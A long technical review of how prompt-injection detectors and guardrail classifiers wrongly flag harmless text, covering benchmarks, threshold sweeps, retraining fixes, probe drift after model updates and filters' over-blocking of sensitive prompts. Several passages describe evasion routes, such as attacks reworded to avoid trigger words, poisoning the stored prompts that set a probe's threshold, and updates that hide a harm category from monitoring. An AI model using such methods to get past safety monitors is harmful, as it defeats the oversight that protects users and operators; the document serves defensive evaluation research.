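A sample of 399 is small for setting a 1% threshold, but the gaps on NotInject are far too large for that to explain. The thresholds for the three dedicated detectors are very low, between 0.004 and 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising them would reduce false alarms on NotInject, but these detectors already miss more than half of the direct attacks. The judge does better on both measures, but it requires running a model with seven billion parameters on every input.

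*Utility Under Attack* (2026), which tests screens for what an agent writes to its memory, reports that a simple regular-expression check flagged only 1.5% of NotInject prompts but caught just 14.4% of direct injections. It gives an over-defense rate of 42.8% for model-based detection and argues that developers can get useful recall with fewer false alarms. Its proposed deterministic screen did no better than the regular expression on either test, so the argument depends on the narrower class of attacks that the screen was designed to catch.

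### Retraining on harmless uses of the same words

Li and Liu propose a fix called Mitigating Over-defense for Free. They first train a detector on public datasets and some machine-written attacks, then run it on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't express malicious intent, so flagging one shows a bias. They use GPT-4o-mini to write 1,000 harmless sentences containing random combinations of one, two or three flagged tokens, and a language model checks the sentences for malicious content. They add these sentences to the training data and train a new detector from scratch, called InjecGuard and later published as PIGuard.

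The table shows how each step changed the results.

| Training | NotInject flagged | Other harmless flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets only | 24.8% | 21.5% | 70.2% |
| Plus 435 machine-written attacks | 35.7% | 18.6% | 76.0% |
| Plus the repair, trained from scratch | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

The second row shows the problem. After Li and Liu added attacks in formats missing from the public datasets, such as CSV files and emails, the detector caught more attacks but flagged many more NotInject prompts. The repair lowered both kinds of false alarm without catching fewer attacks. Fine-tuning the existing detector on the new sentences, instead of training a new one from scratch, lowered the NotInject rate only to 31.9%. An older method for removing shortcuts lowered it to 13.3%, but the share of attacks caught fell to 65.5%.

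The repair also makes the detector miss more attacks, though. With 500 generated sentences, it flagged 25.4% of NotInject and caught 80.6% of attacks; with 2,000, it flagged 7.4% and caught 71.1%. Li and Liu chose 1,000 because it gave the best average, apparently on the same test sets they use for their main results, which makes those results somewhat optimistic.

A bigger concern is that the training sentences closely resemble the test sentences. GPT-4o-mini generated both from the same prompt template, using one, two or three attack words in each sentence. PINT's hard-benign prompts are a more independent check, and the repair reduced false alarms on them only from 12.1% to 8.9%. In the agent tests described earlier, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless tool outputs, more than twice its rate on NotInject.

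*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) tests training a detector on harmless text that contains attack words. The reasoning is that a detector can look strong on attacks and ordinary text but still over-block realistic prompts.

### Attack words in a particular application

NotInject prompts are not tied to any application, but a deployed detector usually protects one whose users ask about similar things. *CAPTURE* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) tested detectors on prompts for six imaginary assistants, covering shopping, Covid questions, films, shares, travel and Python code. Each harmless prompt combines a normal question for that assistant, a linking phrase containing a NotInject attack word, and a second harmless request. The attacks have the same three parts, but they end in a malicious instruction and their linking phrases are reworded to avoid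 obvious attack words. A detector that relies on words alone should therefore flag the harmless prompts and miss the attacks.

The table gives the lowest and highest rates across the six assistants. CaptureGuard, which Kholkar and Ahuja trained on their own generated data, covers only films, shares and Python.

| Detector | Harmless prompts flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 27.1% to 82.3% | 15.0% to 30.6% |
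| Prompt-Guard | 24.1% to 100% | 0% |
| Deepset | 16.9% to 100% | 0% to 1.4% |
| Fmops | 0% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 0.9% to 99.7% | 35.7% to 100% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 2.6% to 13.2% | 7.3% to 16.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B as judge | 20.1% to 62.5% | 58.2% to 76.4% |
| CaptureGuard | 0% to 2.1% | 0% to 0.2% |

A detector's false-positive rate can vary widely between applications. Deepset flagged 16.9% of harmless travel prompts and every harmless Python prompt. ProtectAI v2 had its highest rate on travel prompts, at 82.3%, and its lowest on Python prompts.

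The results for InjecGuard and Fmops look wrong. On five of the six assistants, InjecGuard flagged at least 98% of the harmless prompts and missed at least 98% of the attacks. It separated the two groups almost perfectly but with the answers reversed, which is exactly the pattern that swapping the "safe" and "injection" labels during scoring would produce. A label mix-up would also explain why Fmops flagged nothing here after flagging about 94% of NotInject. Kholkar and Ahuja interpret InjecGuard's figures as extreme over-sensitivity and don't consider a scoring error. Until someone repeats the test, the figures for both detectors are poor evidence of how they behave.

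CaptureGuard's results are excellent, but its test prompts came from the same process as its training prompts. It flagged 21.0% of the NotInject prompts, compared with 12.7% for InjecGuard, and caught 54.8% of the BIPIA attacks, compared with InjecGuard's 68.3%. Training on one application's data seems to help mostly with very similar prompts. GPT-4o's low error rates may also be biased, because GPT-4o wrote the prompts. Kholkar and Ahuja acknowledge this, and report that human checkers agreed with about 90% of GPT-4o's classifications.

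### Newer guard models on NotInject

In September 2026 Lek and colleagues ran eight guard models on NotInject. They were mainly testing LLaDA-Guard, their own model, which they designed to avoid shortcuts by changing what the model has to predict. Most guard models read a prompt and predict one word, "safe" or "unsafe", and a single suspicious phrase can be enough to decide it. LLaDA-Guard instead estimates how probable the whole text x would be under each label:

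score = log p(x | unsafe) − log p(x | safe)

It flags the text if the score is above zero. Every word contributes to both probabilities, so one alarming word should matter less. The table shows how many of the 113 prompts in each group the models flagged.

| Guard model | One attack word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 2 (1.77%) | 6 (5.31%) | 12 (10.62%) |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 1 | 4 |
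| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| NemoGuard | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ShieldGemma | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Granite's rise from 2 to 12 is probably more than chance, though the change in topics may have contributed. The other increases were four prompts or fewer. As in 2024, Llama Guard 3 flagged one prompt, in the three-word group.

These rates are far lower than those of most detectors in the 2024 table, but the two sets of models do different jobs. Lek and colleagues tested models that screen for harmful content, and harmless sentences containing "ignore" rarely resemble requests for weapons or abuse. Their test on NotInject included no injections, so a low rate could mean that a model rarely detects injections at all. LLaDA-Guard flagged none of the 339 prompts, so its true rate could be up to about 0.9% by the 3/n rule. It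 flagged 12.1% of PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as questions about killing mosquitoes.

### From machine-written prompts to real text

Language models wrote the prompts in both NotInject and CAPTURE, and some sound unnatural. One harmless CAPTURE prompt follows a question about how Python functions work with "once that's obeyed", a phrase that few real users would type. A detector might flag such stilted sentences more often than natural ones, so these tests could overstate over-defense. But Li and Liu warn that NotInject may understate it in specialised fields such as healthcare and finance, because it contains little text from them.

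People write harmless text that looks like an attack. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) searched a month of issues, pull requests and comments on the code-hosting site GitHub for 3,721 phrases typical of injections. After the researchers removed the output of AI review tools and text by repository owners, 123 matches remained, and a manual review found that 116 were false positives. Of these, 53 were ordinary English such as "return exactly", 29 were vulnerability reports or security discussions that quoted attacks, and 12 were tests of input filters and injection detectors. Precision on the remaining matches was therefore about 6%, but the false-positive rate can't be calculated because the study doesn't give the number of harmless texts searched.

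To estimate a detector's false-positive rate on ordinary traffic from a test like NotInject, a deployer also needs to know what share of harmless requests contain attack words. With Biswas's threshold, ProtectAI v2 flagged 1% of standard harmless prompts and 46% of NotInject. If 1% of a service's harmless requests resembled NotInject and the rest resembled the standard prompts, the overall false-positive rate would be about 1.5%. At 10%, it would be 5.5%. None of these studies measured that share, which is probably much higher for a security help desk than for a pharmacy chatbot.

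## Threshold sweeps of prompt-injection detectors

Most of the tests with attack words ran each detector at a single threshold. A threshold sweep measures how many more attacks a detector misses as its threshold rises. Researchers score every test prompt once, then calculate the false-positive rate and the share of attacks caught at each threshold between 0 and 1.

### Harmless prompts about security

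*PIDS-Bench* used a sweep to look for a threshold that would combine good detection with few false alarms on hard-benign prompts. Its 35,000 prompts, slightly more than half of them injections, were divided into training, validation and test sets. The researchers trained a linear classifier based on word frequencies, as well as two small language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. For each detector, they chose the threshold with the highest F1 on the validation set. They trained each detector five times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples.

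They then tested the detectors on 1,472 hard-benign prompts that were not in the training set. Of these, 872 came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, OpenAssistant and Dolly, which are public collections of chat prompts and instructions. A topic filter selected them for subjects such as security, system prompts and instructions, whether or not any detector flagged them. The team wrote the other 600 for the benchmark in eight equal groups, including security education, guardrail design and role-play fiction. Two annotators checked a sample of 200 prompts and disagreed about one. The first annotator judged 197 to be harmless, so mislabelled attacks can't account for many of the flags.

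The table gives each detector's average over the five seeds. The first four columns use a threshold of 0.5, and the last gives the lowest rate on the public prompts at any threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or above.

| Detector | F1 on test set | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Public hard-benign flagged | Curated hard-benign flagged | Lowest rate on public prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 0.966 | 5.1% | 46.2% | 33.2% | 24.1% |
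| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 2.5% | 46.1% | 48.4% | 27.7% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 1.2% | 31.4% | 48.1% | 22.6% |

DeBERTa reached an F1 of 0.988 but flagged almost a third of the public hard-benign prompts. The researchers' target was an F1 of at least 0.95 with at most 10% of those prompts flagged, and none of the three detectors met it at any threshold on any seed. About half the test prompts are attacks, and an F1 of 0.95 requires a detector to catch at least 90% of them.

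Raising the threshold helps little because the detectors rarely give scores in the middle of the range. In one DeBERTa run, 62.8% of the hard-benign prompts scored 0.1 or less and 32.1% scored 0.9 or more, so moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 would clear only about 5% of them. The researchers also rescaled the scores to match real probabilities more closely, which roughly halved the calibration error. The false-positive rate stayed the same because rescaling keeps the prompts in the same order and leaves a score of 0.5 at 0.5.

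The gap in the middle of the score range also makes the best threshold unstable. Across five seeds, the thresholds chosen for DeBERTa on the validation set were 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904. F1 hardly changed across seeds because few test prompts score between those values. The linear classifier trains deterministically, so its threshold was 0.518 on every run. A deployer who retrains a neural detector should therefore choose the threshold again, even if the training data are the same. The seed has a larger effect on the false-positive rate for hard-benign prompts. With F1 at 0.95 or above, DistilBERT's lowest false-positive rate on the public prompts was 12.3% on its best seed and 38.8% on its worst, so it could be worth training several copies and comparing their false alarms.

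DistilBERT can keep false alarms low if it is allowed to miss more attacks. When the researchers dropped the F1 requirement and chose thresholds using the hard-benign labels, it caught 78.9% of attacks while flagging at most 5% of all 1,472 prompts. Deployers without those labels can expect worse results. Whether missing a fifth of the attacks is acceptable depends on the cost rule. The figures for DeBERTa are hard to reconcile. The paper gives 15.5% as its lowest false-positive rate with at least half the attacks caught, but also reports a threshold that meets the 10% target while catching 92.2%.

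### Extra training on harmless prompts

If moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem, a developer can try retraining the detector. *PIDS-Bench* added 419 hard negatives (harmless examples that resemble attacks) to the training set and retrained both language models. None of the 419 appeared in the test sets.

| Detector | Curated prompts flagged, before and after | Public prompts flagged, before and after |
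|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 48.1% → 0.1% | 31.4% → 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | 48.4% → 1.2% | 46.1% → 39.0% |

The new examples removed nearly all the false alarms on curated prompts but almost none of DeBERTa's on public ones, so a test that used only curated prompts would have suggested that the problem was solved. DistilBERT's seven-point improvement on public prompts varied too much between seeds to rule out chance. F1 did not drop on the ordinary test set, but it fell by one to three points on prompts from specialised fields.

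The likely reason is that the added examples were curated prompts. The detectors probably learned to treat that style of security question as harmless, and the curated test prompts share the style. Prompts from real users are less uniform. Many give the model instructions, such as asking it to "act as" somebody. Role-play attacks, which made up about 15% of the injections in the benchmark, often begin the same way. DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of the public prompts with such explicit instructions and 24.7% of the rest. The rate also varied by source, from 37.0% for LMSYS prompts to 18.3% for OpenAssistant and 4.7% for Dolly. LMSYS is the only one of the three that supplied no harmless training examples.

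Increasing the number of hard negatives from 100 to 419 made no consistent difference on the public prompts. The researchers didn't try hard negatives from real conversations, the obvious next experiment. Li and Liu's retraining was similarly limited and helped far more on NotInject, whose sentences resembled those added in training, than on an independent set.

### Off-the-shelf detectors

The 22.6% to 27.7% minimum applies only to the detectors the team trained. The team also ran four published models at their default settings, including DeBERTa-PI, a prompt-injection classifier, and the one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3.

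| Detector | Public hard-benign flagged | Curated hard-benign flagged | Attacks caught | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 8.3% | 41.0% | 85.8% | 0.904 |
| DeBERTa-PI | 82.5% | 77.3% | 94.4% | 0.804 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86 million parameters) | 10.2% | 22.3% | 36.9% | 0.539 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 23.7% | 9.7% | 42.0% | 0.569 |

ProtectAI v2 flagged only 8.3% of the public prompts, so a classifier can distinguish most of them from attacks. But it missed 14.2% of the attacks and flagged 41.0% of the curated prompts. Lowering its threshold to 0.002, the best value on the validation set, raised the share of attacks caught to 91.3% and the share of all hard-benign prompts flagged from 21.6% to 32.2%. Its F1 was then 0.929, short of 0.95. Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 flagged fewer hard-benign prompts overall but missed more than half of the attacks.

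Changing the format of a harmless prompt can also trigger these detectors. The researchers made three versions of each of 333 hard-benign prompts: one inside JSON, as a tool might return it, one padded with other text, and one with an opening like a system prompt. ProtectAI v2 flagged 45.3% of these versions and DeBERTa-PI flagged all of them. The researchers' own DeBERTa detector flagged 71.9% of the JSON versions and 91.8% of those with a system-prompt opening. Flag rates can also vary by subject in text that was not chosen to look suspicious. The linear classifier flagged 25.2% of harmless passages from European Court of Human Rights cases, 1.2% of financial texts and no medical ones.

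The researchers warn that the hard-benign figures are stress rates and do not estimate how often a deployed detector would block harmless requests. As with NotInject, the deployed rate depends on how many of a service's requests resemble the test prompts.

### Attacks caught at very low false-positive rates

In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) started from the false-positive rate a deployer could tolerate and measured how many attacks each detector still caught. They used roughly 24,000 test prompts, including ordinary chat questions, tasks from applications such as text summarisers, and injections placed inside the data those applications process. They treated all chat questions as harmless, since people rarely try to hijack their own conversation, and removed toxic ones with a moderation tool.

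At its default threshold of 0.5, the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard caught 22.8% of attacks and flagged 2.9% of harmless prompts. Raising the threshold to 0.99988 lowered the false-positive rate to about 1% but cut the share of attacks caught to 12.8%. Meta had reported catching 71% at a 1% false-positive rate on its own tests. The table shows the share of attacks each detector caught when the researchers set its threshold for a given false-positive rate. PromptShield is also the name of the detector they trained, which has versions built on DeBERTa and on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

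| Detector | AUROC | At 1% FPR | At 0.5% | At 0.1% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.705 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Fmops | 0.754 | 13.0% | 8.4% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| PromptShield (DeBERTa) | 0.976 | 43.2% | 40.5% | 31.5% | 0% |
| PromptShield (Llama 3.1) | 0.998 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |

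Prompt Guard has the highest AUROC of the older detectors, but InjecGuard catches more attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. Two of the detectors scored so many harmless prompts at the very top of the scale that no threshold below 1 brought their false-positive rate down to 0.05%.

The crowding of scores near 1 may also have affected the *PIDS-Bench* sweep. *PIDS-Bench* searched for thresholds in steps of 0.002, but Prompt Guard's false alarms were still falling between 0.999 and 0.99988. If the full sweep used the same steps, it would have jumped from 0.998 to 1 and missed any useful thresholds in between. The finding that no threshold works could then be too pessimistic for DistilBERT and DeBERTa. A finer sweep of the same scores would show whether it is.

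For PromptShield's larger version, lowering an already low false-positive rate lets through many more attacks for each false block avoided. In a million requests containing 1,000 attacks, lowering the rate from 1% to 0.1% avoids about 9,000 false blocks and misses about 295 more attacks, or about 30 false blocks avoided per additional miss. Lowering it again to 0.05% avoids about 500 false blocks and misses about 178 more attacks, or roughly three per additional miss. An operator who considers a missed attack as bad as ten false blocks should therefore make the first reduction but not the second.

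These results favour PromptShield in several ways. Jacob and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test data, which a deployer can't do, and say in retrospect that they should have used their validation set. They built many of the training and test attacks with the same four techniques, although they changed the linking phrases. The harmless prompts are ordinary, so the test doesn't show how the detector would treat questions about prompt injection. The older detectors' results also depend heavily on the test. ProtectAI v2 caught 2.0% of attacks here at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 45.2% of direct attacks in Biswas's tests at the same nominal rate.

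Model size and training data both made a large difference. At a 1% false-positive rate, the DeBERTa version, which has 184 million parameters, caught less than half as many attacks as the Llama version, which costs much more to run on every request. When trained on 1,000 examples instead of 20,000, the Llama version caught 62.0% of attacks at that rate. Training on chat questions reduced false alarms on them but lowered detection. With thresholds set for a 0.05% false-positive rate on application prompts, a detector trained on both kinds of text flagged 0.06% of chat questions, and one trained only on application text flagged 0.32%. On application prompts, the detector trained on both caught 53.7% of attacks, compared with 70.9% for the one trained only on application text. A company that screens only its own application's traffic might prefer the application-only detector, while a model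 provider that screens everyone's chats would probably need the one trained on both.

*PIShield* (2025) describes a detector that reads a language model's internal representations, and claims that it has the lowest average false-positive and missed-attack rates of the methods compared. A better detector can lower both rates at once, which changing the threshold cannot do. The paper also reports that several competing detectors flagged a very high share of harmless long documents, a problem that tests on short prompts would miss.

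Lowering the threshold to catch more attacks can fail too. Biswas kept each detector's threshold at the value that gave a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary prompts and tried other kinds of attack. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of these attacks, depending on the detector and the attack. All three dedicated detectors did badly on instructions hidden in emails and tables that told the model to do something harmless-looking, such as translate its answer. The missed attacks had average scores between 0 and 0.01, partly because a missed attack must score below the threshold and the thresholds were already between 0.004 and 0.028. Thresholds this low also leave very little room to lower them further.

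### When the main model changes

A fixed threshold can stop working well after deployment. In tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, this happened when the prompts changed from curated to real ones. Changing the main model can have the same effect on a probe, because the probe takes that model's activations as input. It doesn't change the score that a detector such as ProtectAI v2 gives a text, because that detector runs its own network on the text.

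Shire and Kim, who also built *PIDS-Bench*, measured the effect of model updates on probes that flag harmful requests rather than injections in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026). They trained a linear probe on the activations of an older model and set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of a stored set of harmless prompts. Then they replaced the model with its successor, kept the same probe and threshold, and reran the test prompts. They did this for 16 public updates of models with up to nine billion parameters, testing two of the updates on two datasets, for 18 comparisons in all. For each comparison, they trained the probe with five seeds and split the harmless prompts into threshold-setting and test sets in 1,000 different ways.

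The researchers count an update as damaging if the false-positive rate at least doubles (failing closed) or falls to half or less (failing open). In the first group of nine comparisons, mostly updates from a base model to its instruction-following version, eight failed closed. In the second group of nine, two failed closed and one failed open. Eight of the updates in the second group are later releases or further training steps of models that already follow instructions, and the ninth starts from a base model and failed closed. The second group is probably closer to what a deployer would face, since few companies put a base model in front of customers. The groups also differ in how the researchers formatted the prompts, so the kind of update may not explain the whole difference.

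The worst case was the update from the base version of Mistral 7B to its instruction-following version, which raised the false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. The share of harmful prompts caught also rose, from 39.6% to 79.1%, much as it would with a lower threshold. Between two versions of Mistral 7B Instruct, the false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its earlier level, and the share of harmful prompts caught halved, from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons.

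A detector's false-positive rate at a fixed threshold can change while its AUROC stays the same. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, so that 1% of them exceed it. If an update raises every score, harmless and harmful, by 1.3 standard deviations, about 15% of harmless prompts will exceed the old threshold. The AUROC doesn't change because the prompts are still in the same order. Real updates also change the spread of the scores. Using only the mean and standard deviation, Shire and Kim could account for the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of cases in the second group, and in 77.3% of the cases where the rate had moved substantially.

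The false-positive rate on hard benign prompts can rise much more than the average rate. When Phi-3.5-mini replaced Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, the probe's false-positive rate on the main test rose by 17%, but it flagged safe XSTest prompts 2.2 times as often. The type of further training also matters. In tests on one Mistral model, the error in the threshold's false-positive rate was five to seven times as large after training on either of two safety datasets as after training on Alpaca's everyday instructions.

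Shire and Kim compared several ways to detect a damaging update without labelling new prompts. Their estimated-rate check runs the stored harmless prompts through the new model, calculates the mean and standard deviation of the probe's scores before and after the update, and uses a bell curve to estimate how far the false-positive rate has moved. It raises an alarm if the rate seems to have doubled or halved. A simpler method counts how many stored prompts now score above the threshold. The table gives the results for 156 combinations of update, dataset and model layer from the first group.

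| Check | Damaging changes detected | Other changes correctly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in AUROC | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of stored prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Test for any change in the score distribution | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The direct count does about as well as the estimate and is easier to explain, so a deployer could reasonably start with that.

The repair is to recompute the threshold from the stored prompts' new scores. In the first group, this returned the false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target, but it doesn't restore the old detection rate. On the Mistral update with the largest rise, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the repair.

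Attackers can target the stored prompts used to set the threshold. With 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% false-positive target, the threshold sits around the tenth-highest score. An attacker who adds ten harmful prompts with very high scores can push the threshold above every harmless prompt's score, and in the tests the repaired probe then caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Using live traffic instead of a stored set can fail when the mix of traffic changes. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% between the two samples, one such method set the threshold so high that detection fell to between 20.5% and 32.0%.

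An attacker who controls the update can also hide one category of harmful prompt from the probe. Shire and Kim trained models to do this while keeping the overall false-positive rate within a factor of 1.5 of normal. For one of three categories, the attack passed both the AUROC check and the estimated-rate check on three of five seeds. A secret set of 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category exposed all of those cases. Shire and Kim designed that test after seeing the attack succeed, and no attacker has yet tried to evade it.

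## Tests of content filters on medical, security and other sensitive text

Content filters are guardrail classifiers that screen for harmful requests and answers. They can wrongly flag harmless text because it contains a word like "kill", just as injection detectors can with "ignore". Their task is harder in one respect, because a harmless request can have the same subject as a harmful one and differ only in the writer's purpose, which the text often doesn't reveal. Nurses ask about overdoses, novelists about murder and security staff about malware. The false-positive rate on such prompts therefore depends heavily on who decided they were harmless, and how.

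### How the test sets were made

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2024) wrote the prompts in XSTest by hand and judged themselves which were safe. The 250 safe prompts fall into ten types of 25 each, including words with two meanings (killing a computer process), figurative language, definitions and historical events. Another 200 prompts are unsafe counterparts, included to catch a classifier that passes everything. Testers calculate the false-positive rate from the safe prompts only, as *Safety for Whom?* (2026) specifies. With 25 prompts per type, one flag moves the rate for that type by four percentage points, so XSTest can't reliably show which types cause false positives.

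OR-Bench is far larger, with about 80,000 prompts, because Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) automated the work. A language model wrote harmful requests, then rewrote them into harmless ones that still sounded alarming. A panel of language models voted on whether each result was harmless. Cui and colleagues also selected a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts that several strong chat models had refused. Selecting on refusals probably also collects prompts whose "harmless" label is doubtful. If 10 of 100 hard prompts were actually harmful, a perfect classifier would appear to have a false-positive rate of 10%.

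PHTest, which includes the question about killing mosquitoes, was also generated automatically. WildJailbreak includes harmless requests in the style of jailbreaks, such as elaborate role-play.

### OR-Bench results depend on the subset

Zhang and colleagues ran three classifiers on 100 hard OR-Bench prompts and 100 ordinary ones. They counted only the classifiers' own blocks, not the main model's refusals. The GuardReasoner-VL classifier handles images as well as text.

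| Classifier | Hard OR-Bench prompts blocked | Ordinary OR-Bench prompts blocked | Harmful prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 78% | 13% | 100% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 76% | 14% | 99% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 10% | 1% | 81% |

On the hard prompts, WildGuard barely separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 separates them much better but lets through 19 of the 100 harmful requests.

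Other studies report much lower rates under the same benchmark name. *PGuard* reports a rate of 8.64% for WildGuard on OR-Bench, and in *HE-Guardrail* Llama Guard rejected 22 of 1,000 prompts (2.2%). Both figures are consistent with the ordinary column above, given the wide margin of error with 100 prompts. The two studies probably used prompts more like the ordinary ones. Percentages from different studies are hard to compare without knowing which subset each tester used.

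Zhang and colleagues describe the hard set as a worst case that does not represent false-positive rates in deployment. The same caution applies to the ordinary set, because its prompts were also meant to sound harmful. WildGuard flagged 13% of the ordinary set but only 0.62% of the everyday instructions in Alpaca.

### Differences between guard models

Lek and colleagues ran thirteen guard models on PHTest, all at a threshold of 0.5. The table also gives each model's average F1 on six other test sets, which mix harmful and harmless prompts or answers.

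| Guard model | Parameters | PHTest prompts flagged | Average F1 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 27 billion | 2.0% | 0.357 |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 2.5% | 0.353 |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 8 billion | 5.2% | 0.781 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 6.8% | 0.758 |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | 10.2% | 0.746 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 8 billion | 12.1% | 0.849 |
| NemoGuard (NVIDIA) | 8 billion | 19.7% | 0.832 |
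| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 8 billion | 19.8% | 0.828 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 23.0% | 0.848 |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 23.8% | 0.825 |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 5 billion | 26.7% | 0.823 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 31.9% | 0.800 |
| Granite Guardian | 2 billion | 72.1% | 0.701 |

The two ShieldGemma models at the top flag little text of any kind, which explains their F1 of about 0.35. They rank harmful text above harmless text fairly well, so a threshold of 0.5 is probably too high for them. Lowering it would catch more harmful text but also flag more harmless text. In the Qwen3Guard and Granite families, but not among the three ShieldGemma models, smaller models flag more harmless prompts. This matters because a deployer who has to check every request has a reason to choose the smallest model.

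LLaDA-Guard has the highest F1 and a moderate false-positive rate, but its developers ran the test. WildGuard has almost the same F1 but flags nearly twice as many PHTest prompts as LLaDA-Guard. In *PGuard*, however, WildGuard flagged the fewest XSTest prompts.

XSTest results are also hard to compare between studies. The percentages in *PGuard* don't correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 250, so its test probably used a modified set or an average of several runs. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes Arbiter, a guard model that writes short arguments for a safe and an unsafe reading of the prompt, then chooses between them. Arbiter flagged 4.80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which is exactly 12 of 250. Its reported F1 of 95.57% implies that it caught 194 of the 200 unsafe ones.

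On WildJailbreak, Arbiter flagged 7.62% of the harmless prompts and AprielGuard, an earlier guard model, flagged 31%. AprielGuard still had a precision of 97% because most of the prompts in the set are harmful. Arbiter's figures imply between nine and ten harmful prompts for every harmless one, so a classifier that flagged every prompt would have a precision of about 90%.

To study how the models reach their verdicts, Lek and colleagues also revealed XSTest prompts from left to right, a tenth at a time, and recorded each model's estimated probability that the prompt was unsafe. Several conventional guard models went from a low estimate to near certainty when an alarming fragment appeared. In one prompt the fragment was "credit card details", and moving it could reverse the verdict. Changing the threshold has little effect when scores are this extreme, as *PIDS-Bench* found for injection detectors.

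### Checking answers instead of questions

A filter that reads the answer has more information than one that reads only the prompt. The question "How do I kill a child process?" is ambiguous out of context, but an answer that explains a Unix command makes the meaning clear. In *PGuard*'s tests, most classifiers flagged fewer answers than prompts.

| Classifier | XSTest prompts | XSTest answers | OR-Bench prompts | OR-Bench answers |
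|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 12.88% | 1.81% | 7.71% | 1.44% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 10.46% | 0.76% | 4.50% | 0.13% |
| WildGuard | 1.07% | 0.38% | 8.64% | 0.24% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 7.65% | 0.71% | 0.30% | 1.25% |
| PolyGuard | 3.82% | 21.75% | 8.72% | 1.01% |

Some of the gain may be illusory, because any filter should pass a refusal from the main model, even though the user got no help. The gain also has large exceptions. PolyGuard, a classifier built for 17 languages, flagged more than a fifth of the XSTest answers.

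*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports the opposite pattern with detectors that read the internal states of LLaDA, a language model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. A detector based on the prompt added no refusals on XSTest, while one based on the response did. Neither result establishes which approach is better in general, because these detectors differ too much from those in the table. The comparison does show that an output check needs its own test on harmless answers.

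### Medical questions

None of these studies breaks down its false positives by subject, so a clinic or pharmacy can't find a rate for questions about illness or drugs. That rate is likely to be higher than on everyday text, because people with very different intentions can ask the same question. A nurse, a worried parent and someone planning suicide could all ask how much paracetamol is fatal. Zhang and colleagues cite an argument by Li and Zhan (2026) that a classifier which reads only the prompt must treat a request like this as harmful, and that this is the root cause of over-blocking. The argument doesn't hold for every filter, since an operator can set the threshold to allow ambiguous requests. But better training alone won't remove the problem, because the prompt doesn't show who is asking or why.

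It also makes the label uncertain. A tester who marks the paracetamol question as harmless has made a policy decision, and a mental-health service might reasonably make a different one. A medical test set therefore needs clinicians to judge the prompts, and it needs to specify which deployment they had in mind.

### Three cloud platforms

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compared the filters that three major cloud platforms, which it did not name, supplied with their models before 10 March 2025. Unit 42 is the threat-research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells its own AI security products. The team used the same main model on all three platforms, switched on every safety filter and set each adjustable threshold to its strictest level. A customer on looser settings would probably see fewer blocks.

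The team sent 1,000 harmless prompts from four public datasets of image descriptions, general-knowledge questions, mathematics problems and Python code. It added some prompts with words such as "drugs" and "kill" in innocent contexts, including a question about the history of the War on Drugs. The team classed the prompts as harmless based on their source and content, and the article describes no separate review. The table shows how many the input filters blocked.

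| Platform | Code review | Mathematics | General knowledge | Images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (0.1%) |
| Platform 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 (0.6%) |
| Platform 3 | 25 | 95 | 6 | 5 | 131 (13.1%) |

Platform 3 is clearly different from the others. The gap between Platforms 1 and 2 could be chance. They blocked different prompts, seven in total, split six to one. Seven tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about one time in eight.

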